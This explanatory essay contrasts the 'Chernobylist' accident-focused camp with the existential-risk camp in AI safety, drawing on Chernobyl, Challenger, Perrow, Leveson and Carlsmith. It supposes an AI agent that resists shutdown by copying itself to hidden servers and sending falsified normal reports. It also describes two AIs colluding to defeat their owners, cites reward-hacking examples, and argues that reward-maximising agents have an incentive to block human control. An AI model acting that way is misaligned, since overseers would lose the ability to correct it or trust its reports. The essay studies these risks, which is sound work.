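# The "Chernobylist" and "X-risk" Camps in AI Safety and How Their Concerns Differ

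## Where the two labels come from and what they mean

A "Chernobylist" worries most that artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use, such as those that run machinery or advise doctors, will fail and cause serious accidents. The name refers to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union. The "X-risk camp" (the "X" stands for "existential") worries most that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Observers apply both labels more often than people claim them for themselves, and a person can have both worries.

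Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a power company lets an AI controller balance supply and demand on its grid. On the hottest evening in decades, the sensor readings are unlike any in the controller's training data. It misclassifies a heavy load as a fault and disconnects lines that were holding the network up. The blackout spreads, backup generators fail in some hospitals, and people die. The controller did not cause the blackout to achieve some goal. Engineers switch it off, restore power by hand and spend the next year finding out what went wrong.

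Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long-running job, such as making a trading business as profitable as possible, along with money, computing accounts and the freedom to choose its own steps. The staff later decide to end the project. A shutdown would leave the job unfinished, so the agent copies itself to servers the company doesn't know about and sends the staff reports in which everything looks normal. By the time anyone notices, it has too much money and too many copies for the company to stop it. At this scale, the police might still be able to. The X-risk camp fears the same behaviour from a system more capable than all the people trying to stop it, in which case nobody would have the chance to investigate what went wrong afterwards.

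### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI agent adapts as it goes and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Agency comes in degrees. A program that spends a day repairing someone's code has a good deal of it, while a chatbot answering a single question has very little. The grid controller is also near the low end.

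A deployed system is an AI system in real use, together with the people, software and equipment around it. This is wider than the usual technical meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a "model" as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a "system" as one or more models plus components such as a chat interface. Neither definition covers surrounding equipment such as power lines, or people such as control-room staff. Chernobylists need the wider term because the accidents they worry about happen when a model interacts with that equipment.

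An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they leave open whose intentions count. The trading agent is misaligned, since its owners wanted profit from a program they could still turn off. The grid controller is not necessarily misaligned, since it had the aim its engineers gave it but misread the situation. Misalignment is not only an X-risk concern, because a system with a badly chosen target can also cause an ordinary accident.

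An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future prospects. The second half of that definition covers a world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people who work on AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities.

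Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and both of the worries described above fall under malfunctions. One subheading covers reliability problems, such as fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. The other covers loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The classification is consistent, because they define a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and nobody intended the trading agent to escape. But it groups a machine that breaks with one that works against its owners, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether those are the same kind of thing.

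Some cases fit neither story well. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control, without any agent escaping or any sudden accident. If the result were permanent, it would count as an existential risk, but it would come about through ordinary deployed systems, most of them working as advertised.

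### Stokes's essay and the pause letter

The word "Chernobylist" probably comes from Jon Stokes, who writes an online newsletter. His *AI Safety*, published on 30 March 2023, describes the tribes forming around the subject, including his own. He had been working on the piece for some weeks when an open letter appeared that he thought illustrated it perfectly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The reasons in the letter range from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart,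 obsolete and replace us". The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, was an early signatory. He signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

Stokes thought the demand made no sense because nobody could say what "more powerful" meant. He argued that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) no longer tracked capability well. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 through many small changes and was asking the public for help measuring the result. He compared the letter to a ban on faster cars from people who hadn't yet worked out what speed is. A day later, the Future of Life Institute clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause covers models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to check, but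 Stokes had just called it an unreliable measure.

The same clarification exempts systems already on the market. This is a big exemption for someone worried about the power grid, since a company could build a dangerous controller on a model far smaller than GPT-4. Elsewhere in the letter, the Future of Life Institute did make requests relevant to this worry, asking developers to make existing systems more accurate and robust, and governments for audits, certification and liability for harm. But the letter's main demand was about the capability of the next model, while a Chernobylist cares more about what people connect existing models to.

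Stokes divided people who worry about AI safety into three groups. The "language police" (his mocking name) worry about models producing offensive language, disinformation and phishing messages. The Chernobylists worry about what happens when people connect poorly understood machine learning models to equipment in the real world, above all to weapons and critical systems. Machine learning is the method behind nearly all current AI. He described the "x-riskers" as absolutely convinced that humanity is doomed the moment artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about such an outcome for decades, as the most prominent x-risker.

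The accident Stokes had in mind could take two forms, "a spectacular industrial accident or a slow-rolling, mostly invisible catastrophe". His example of the slow kind is a medical language model that gets certain drug interactions wrong. The slow kind is easy to overlook because the word "Chernobyl" brings an explosion to mind, and a prescribing error spread thinly over thousands of hospitals would look nothing like one and might not look like an event at all.

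Stokes counted both himself and the writer David Chapman as Chernobylists. According to Stokes, Chapman wanted AI development to slow down, while Stokes called himself an accelerationist and wanted to keep building, using AI to clean up the chaos it creates. Chapman (2023) recommended the essay the same day as an "excellent survey of positions" but didn't say whether he accepted the label.

Stokes wrote the essay as a member of one of his own categories, so it isn't a neutral survey. He called the x-risk worry "sci-fi nonsense" and mocked two other groups, the "boomers", who force AI into existing culture-war quarrels, and the "intelligence deniers", who reject the idea that anyone can measure intelligence. Within a day, after readers objected that many x-riskers think doom is a serious possibility rather than a certainty, he added a note granting the point. The weaker version is the better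 definition, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and regards that as the most important fact about AI belongs in the X-risk camp as much as someone who is sure of extinction.

### A rare word and a common comparison

The label "Chernobylist" has not caught on. *A guide to the AI tribes*, which Justen wrote for journalists new to the subject, covers AI safety, ethics and bias, accelerationism, the "Tech Right" and the MAGA base, but not Chernobylists. Bristow and colleagues also do not include them among the other identities they list, such as security professionals, libertarians and the open-source community.

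Justen defines a tribe as a group whose members share beliefs, a feeling of comradeship and some common infrastructure, such as events, funders or forums. Justen leaves out the view that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Chernobylists would be left out for the same reason. The X-risk camp easily counts as a tribe. It has had the web forum LessWrong since the 2000s, and by Justen's count the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI since 2016. The X-risk camp therefore has a community at its core, whereas "Chernobylist" names an opinion that people mostly hold independently of one another.

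The comparison with Chernobyl is much more common than the label "Chernobylist", and people who use it aren't necessarily Chernobylists. In June 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in the Guardian whether regulation would have to wait for a disaster on that scale. According to the summary in AInauten's *Will it take a Chernobyl-scale disaster for us to regulate AI?* (2026), the dangers he listed include AI that improves itself and AI that carries out cyberattacks on its own, which are quite different from a mishandled power grid. Futurism's *Blast Radius* uses the phrase "Chernobyl-style crisis" to introduce a discussion of bioweapons and concentrated economic power. In both places, "Chernobyl" indicates how severe a disaster might be but little about how it would happen.

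### How the division differs from others

The better-known split in this field is between AI ethics and AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes AI safety as work on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and AI ethics as work on present-day problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Neither description covers an AI controller that brings down a power grid. The X-risk camp corresponds closely to "AI safety" in this narrow sense, but Chernobylists are not simply AI ethicists.

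They do agree with the ethicists about how likely it is that anyone will build autonomous agents that people cannot control. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to this estimate, and describe the ethics side as thinking the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Stokes would agree, but he differs from the ethicists on which harms deserve attention. He considered toxic language a petty concern and fears of mass disinformation overblown, and worried instead about accidents that kill a lot of people.

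Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI. He would like the ethics and safety camps to ally against accelerationism. Stokes doesn't fit this division because he is both a Chernobylist and an accelerationist.

The division is also not between near-term and long-term risks. Häggström wants to retire those terms even for the older dispute. In 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. The terms don't suit this division either, because accidents will continue for as long as people deploy AI systems, and much of the X-risk camp expects the crisis it fears to come soon.

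Some scholars would rather not divide the field at all. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that it should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, each judged on its merits. On this view, Chernobylists and the X-risk camp are colleagues with different specialities. The position is attractive, but it leaves open how to divide money and attention between them.

A more recent split runs through the AI safety community itself. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute distinguishes people who want to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work) "safely" from people who don't want to race at all. The racers typically argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own company or country had better build it first. To tell the two sides apart, Tegmark uses a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute that calls for a prohibition on developing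 superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures. Tegmark says he invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign and none did. Yet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all endorsed a 2023 statement that, in Justen's account, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two people can therefore share the X-risk camp's fear and want opposite policies, because Tegmark's split is over what to do about superintelligence, while Chernobylists and the X-risk camp differ over what they think will go wrong.

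*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, often putting its probability above 95 percent. Worriers put it anywhere from under 0.1 percent to over 90 percent, for reasons that include misuse and the collapse of democratic order as well as rogue AI. Dismissers think existential risk should play no part in policy, some because they believe dangerous AI is far off, others because they expect control to be easy or dislike every proposed remedy. Stokes's first sketch of the x-riskers describes only the doomers, and his correction includes many of the worriers. He fits the dismisser category himself, but the scheme covers only attitudes to existential risk, so it leaves out his expectation that AI will cause deadly accidents.

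It also can't distinguish him from someone who expects nothing to go wrong, or show what he shares with a reader who commented on his essay. The reader thought "Chernobylism" was obviously correct and that some AI catastrophes of that type were basically certain, but saw no conflict between this view and the fear that AI might kill everyone. The reader argued that this possibility was extremely serious as long as it was "not obviously dismissible", because the losses would equal at least a million Chernobyls.

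## The Chernobylist case that AI is dangerous machinery

Chernobylists argue that AI can be dangerous even if it has no plans of its own and nobody intends harm. AI systems fail in ways that even their developers find hard to predict, and competition pushes companies and governments to put these systems into critical functions before anyone understands the failures. Once an AI system is part of a power grid or a hospital, a fault can spread to everything around it faster than the operators can react. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes AI accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices.

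### Faults that tests miss

Epic, an American hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records used for testing contained that information, but a tool meant to warn doctors has to work before they prescribe anything.

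Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Both faults look obvious in hindsight, but they didn't come up in testing because testers can only try the conditions they think of. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that also tempts people to hand over more work and check less of it.

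### How careful organisations drift

The evidence about competition comes mostly from other industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years that the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. On the night before Challenger's last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to launch. Managers overruled the engineers, sincerely believing that the shuttle would be fine.

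Commercial competition contributed more directly to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. After Airbus announced a new rival, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The final version relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not override it in time. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Boeing had told regulators that the system already worked well on a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots about the differences.

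Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures at AI companies. Every model a company releases without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next one. The companies also define, run and enforce most of the safety tests that could delay a release, much as Boeing's own employees did a large part of the certification work for the American aviation regulator. This account of how an AI disaster could happen is convincing, but it is a poor guide to how likely one is, because Barkett and colleagues chose three notorious failures and acknowledge that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends badly.

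### The accident at Chernobyl

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking a series of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible, but its safety advisory group later shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), better known as INSAG-7.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. At Chernobyl, the water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the "voids" are steam bubbles). Hotter fuel slows the reaction, which compensated for the steam effect at normal power. According to the OECD Nuclear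 Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the steam effect dominated below about 20 percent of full power, and the reactor became prone to sudden surges.

The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most of them had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod again replaced that water with graphite, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core before slowing it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

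The accident happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, as it spun down after a loss of outside power, could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They planned the test for a routine shutdown on 25 April 1986, but the grid's dispatcher asked for more electricity, and the reactor stayed at half power until about eleven that night. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of the maximum. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was holding the reaction down. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate but could only reach 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test although it called for 700.

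The test began at 1:23 in the morning. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was powering slowed too, leaving less water and more steam in the core, which raised the power. Someone then triggered the emergency shutdown. The IAEA isn't certain what started the surge but considers the control rods' entry into the core "probably a decisive contributory factor". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that power peaked at 100 times normal output. Two explosions destroyed the core and blew off the roof. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks. At least 5 percent of the core escaped into the environment.

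In 1992 the IAEA corrected most of the claim, common in popular accounts, that the operators had switched off the safety systems. The operators did block the emergency cooling system, but the test procedure called for it, the chief engineer had approved it, and it made no difference to the accident. They also disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as the rules required at low power. With the control rods where they were, this shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. They never disabled a third protection that the Soviet experts had listed as disabled. The IAEA still criticised the operators severely for improvising when the test went wrong and for leaving too few rods in the core. But the control room had no convenient display of how much control the rods still provided. A computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and nobody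 had taught the operators that the reactor was unstable when the figure was low.

Others had known about the flaw in the rods since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered it. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Chernobyl's operators also knew little about a related accident at Leningrad in 1975. The Soviet regulator had approved the reactor although it broke many of the country's own design rules. The IAEA attributed all this to a poor "safety culture", a term its advisory group had coined in its first report on the accident.

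The causes of the Chernobyl accident remained in dispute. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA was wrong to think the water was already close to boiling as it entered the core. This argument matters less for the comparison with AI because the IAEA itself thought that several of the reactor's weaknesses could each have caused much the same accident.

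Chernobyl supports most of the Chernobylist argument. The reactor behaved well in ordinary conditions but became unstable in conditions that nobody had properly studied, much like the hypothetical grid controller on the hottest evening in decades. Demand for electricity helped to put the reactor in that unstable state, and a power surge destroyed the core within seconds. The comparison is weaker on unpredictability, because people had already found the control rod flaw and could have fixed it. AI may be less predictable, since it is much harder to find the equivalent of a badly designed rod inside a large model. However, unlike a reactor core, which contains the energy that destroys it, a model on a server can do physical damage only through whatever people connect it to, and they can choose to connect it to less.

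### Accidents as a normal result

Two years before Chernobyl, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter how many safeguards people add. He developed the theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a misunderstanding of the reactor's condition.

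Perrow's theory has two conditions. The first is complex interactions, in which parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see or understand at the time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health care workers, explains that in practice no single operator can immediately foresee an action's effects. The second is tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly affects the others and leaves no slack to recover. Either condition may be manageable alone. When a system has both, small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

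"Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent. An Ohio University *Book Review* quotes Perrow as saying, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He was pessimistic about safeguards because they add complexity too. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. The Chernobyl operators were testing a safety measure when the accident happened. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be disastrous enough.

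Chernobyl and Challenger seem to support Perrow's theory less strongly than a review in MIT Technology Review (2000) claimed when it called them perfect confirmations. Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards before such disasters and organisations failed to act, so it is a misconception to see them as freak accidents from unforeseeable interactions. The history of the rods at Ignalina is strong evidence for their reading. Perrow's theory still describes the position of the people on shift at Chernobyl that night, who could not have worked out in the time available that the shutdown would speed up the reaction.

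### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts Perrow's two conditions but not his conclusion. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that he was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't need to predict every cause of an accident to limit its effects. For example, they can equip a ship with lifeboats without listing all the ways it could sink.

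Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts were reliable in this sense. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during the descent, they produced a brief false signal. Engineers had written the software to treat such a signal as contact with the ground, so it shut down the engines too early. The designers had missed this interaction between the legs and the software. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. An engineer who examines a valve and finds it reliable still can't tell from the valve whether the plant is safe.

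Whether an AI model meets Perrow's two conditions, complexity and tight coupling, depends partly on where it is used. A large model is complex almost anywhere, since even its developers can't trace most of what happens inside it, but its coupling depends on how people use it. A chatbot is loosely coupled to its surroundings if it suggests wording that a person reads before sending. If a grid company gives the same model authority to disconnect power lines, the coupling is tight because the model's errors take effect within seconds. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems together with their surroundings as complex systems prone to rare but large cascades. This is a reason to think such cascades are possible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often they will happen.

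Leveson's distinction applies to much current work on AI safety. Kroll and colleagues point out that benchmarks (standard tests), alignment training and "red teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, all examine the model, which is only one part of the system. They consider such work necessary but not enough. One of their examples is a model that American health-care providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but missed this problem because it lay in the relation between the model's target and the society around it.

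For the invented grid controller, engineers following this approach would improve the model, but they might also cap the number of lines it can disconnect without a person's approval, or keep enough staff who can run the grid by hand. Perrow might ask whether the grid needs the controller at all. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They show that ordinary accidents come from whole systems, but this doesn't justify rejecting the question, because it leaves open whether one part of a system could someday act against the rest.

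### Small chances and shared causes

Suppose that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing badly each time it acts. This sounds very safe. But the chance of getting through a million independent actions without a failure is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

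A widely used AI system could make a million important decisions in a day, while a person who makes a dozen a day would need more than two centuries to make that many.

This calculation depends on the failures being independent. Suppose instead that a million copies of a model share one flaw, and that a single rare event triggers it in all of them. The average failure rate can still be one in a million, but the copies all fail together on very rare occasions instead of failing one at a time. A long record without accidents is then weak evidence of safety, which makes the false confidence that preceded the Challenger launch even more dangerous.

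Engineers often respond to small failure rates by adding a second check. If two independent checks each miss 1 percent of faults, both will miss only 0.01 percent, or one fault in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause. Then 0.1 percent of all faults get past both checks together, and the remaining misses, 0.9 percent for each check, coincide only by chance:

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11 percent

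This is roughly eleven times as many missed faults, and further checks of the same kind barely help. A third independent check would have reduced the misses to one in a million, but if the shared cause affects all three checks, about 0.1 percent of faults still get through because all of the checks miss them.

This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Backups protect against random faults but do little against a mistake repeated in each of them. Dulac and colleagues give the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after taking off from Miami, because mechanics had installed new oil plugs without seals in every engine.

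AI makes this mistake easy to repeat. A company may use one language model to do a job and another to check the results. If both learned from similar data, or are versions of the same model, they will probably share some blind spots. The one-tenth figure above is only an illustration, and the true share would vary. Kroll and colleagues warn about organisations that multiply small failure probabilities for individual parts and get a false sense of control from the tiny result.

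### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the fullest recent argument for a view close to the Chernobylist one. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They look for its dangers in how people use it, and they recommend methods from Leveson's field. But they are much calmer than a Chernobylist.

One reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work. The last takes decades. Electricity had little effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous uses to spread most slowly of all. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about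 individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If this pattern holds, people will have time to find faults while the stakes are still low. A Chernobylist instead expects competition to put AI into critical functions too early.

They are also more confident that AI can be controlled. They think having a person approve every decision works poorly, because the person ends up approving everything without scrutiny or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer to audit systems before use, monitor them for unusual behaviour and give them access only to what each task requires. They would add fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010,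 in which automated trading probably played a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to make most companies careful, with regulation filling the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo took the lead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that this hasn't worked for social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product. Stokes's faulty medical model looks more like the social media case, because people might never trace the extra deaths to the software.

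Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe AI. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because a power station's accidents mostly harm the country that runs it. Chernobyl fits this argument poorly, because its fallout reached many parts of Europe and the Soviet authorities had tolerated a known flaw even though their own citizens lived next to the reactors. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because so much about it is secret. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it leaves out the armed systems that worried Stokes.

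Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb failures, recover and improve. Since nobody can foresee every accident, they want to limit the damage and learn from it, for instance with early-warning systems and better reporting of failures. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because many products would then depend on the same few models. In the 2000s, worms spread through huge numbers of computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows. Relying on a few AI models would create the same common-cause problem across a whole economy, and they worry about this as much as Chernobylists do.

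### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. Its first objection, which doesn't depend on that forecast, is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful users of AI, such as hospitals that spend months choosing a sepsis tool, while the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption.

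Many doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used it daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against relying on figures like these, because someone who has used AI may use it very little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are the wrong measure, because an official could choose a country's tariff rates with a chatbot in a single session. Some journalists suspected in 2025 that this had happened in the United States, but the government denied it.

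The objection is sound, and it strengthens the Chernobylist case. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot bypasses all the checks that made hospitals slow to buy AI. The doctor keeps control and can ignore a bad answer, but the advice is used directly in critical work, and a mistake in one popular model could affect thousands of patients at once.

The AI Futures Project also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's description of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero once researchers know more. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to an asteroid that astronomers have not yet tracked well enough to rule out a collision, and contrast it with nuclear war, where more research would not settle the risk. The AI Futures Project disputes this distinction. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk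 of dying in a nuclear war, and a few unknown facts could change that estimate as well. It also argues that, even if the distinction were valid, being unsure whether a danger exists is no reason to act as if it doesn't. In early March 2020, for example, some commentators dismissed the chance of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions.

A Chernobylist can't easily accept the objection about control without changing their view. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits, monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is close to human ability, because they work against faults and ordinary criminals. But good computer security isn't enough for an intelligence agency, which also has to know whether its own employees are working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks that very capable AI will create the same problem. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United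 States and China each rely on a misaligned AI to defend against the other's, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Both defences fail together, as the airliner's engines did, except that the AIs cause this failure deliberately.

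## The X-risk case that goal-directed AI could end human control

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two AIs deliberately defeat their owners' defences. The X-risk case rests on this difference between a system that malfunctions and one that works against people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares the second kind with nuclear contamination in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He notes that contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread and isn't more intelligent than the people containing it.

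The X-risk camp argues that developers are building systems that plan and act on their plans, but that training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals the developers intended. In this view, a capable agent with the wrong goal has reason to resist correction, and if it is capable enough to succeed, people can't undo the failure.

### How a useful agent could end up with the wrong goal

Companies want AI agents, but *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that what makes agents useful also makes them dangerous. A system can finish a long job in a messy world only if it keeps returning to its objective whenever something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale, changing its plans whenever an opponent spoils them but always playing to win. An agent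 whose goal is to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall. MIRI's definition of goal-oriented behaviour requires only that a system persistently changes the world to bring about a particular outcome, not that it has desires or feelings.

Developers choose a way of scoring a modern AI system's behaviour and adjust the system until it scores well, rather than writing a goal into it. This can go wrong in two ways. The score may measure the wrong thing, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Or the score may be right, but the system learns some other goal that happened to earn high scores during training, which is an inner alignment failure. Thorstad (2026) mentions examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he rejects the conclusion that the X-risk camp draws from them. One agent, rewarded for leaving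 few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned the goal of collecting keys, and in new environments with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and compares it with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, but they acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them do that until they invented junk food. The comparison is useful but loose. Discussing a similar comparison with chimpanzees, Carlsmith points out that they did nothing to steer human evolution, while developers control much of how they build and train an AI.

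Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, may give the system another reason to resist human control. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, which means blocking human control. He discusses several remedies, such as training systems to imitate people or to optimise only for the near future. These all seem to make the system less capable, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't.

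### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the worry into an argument with six premises and gave each one a probability, conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The argument concerns agents that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power over people and the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

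| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
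| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

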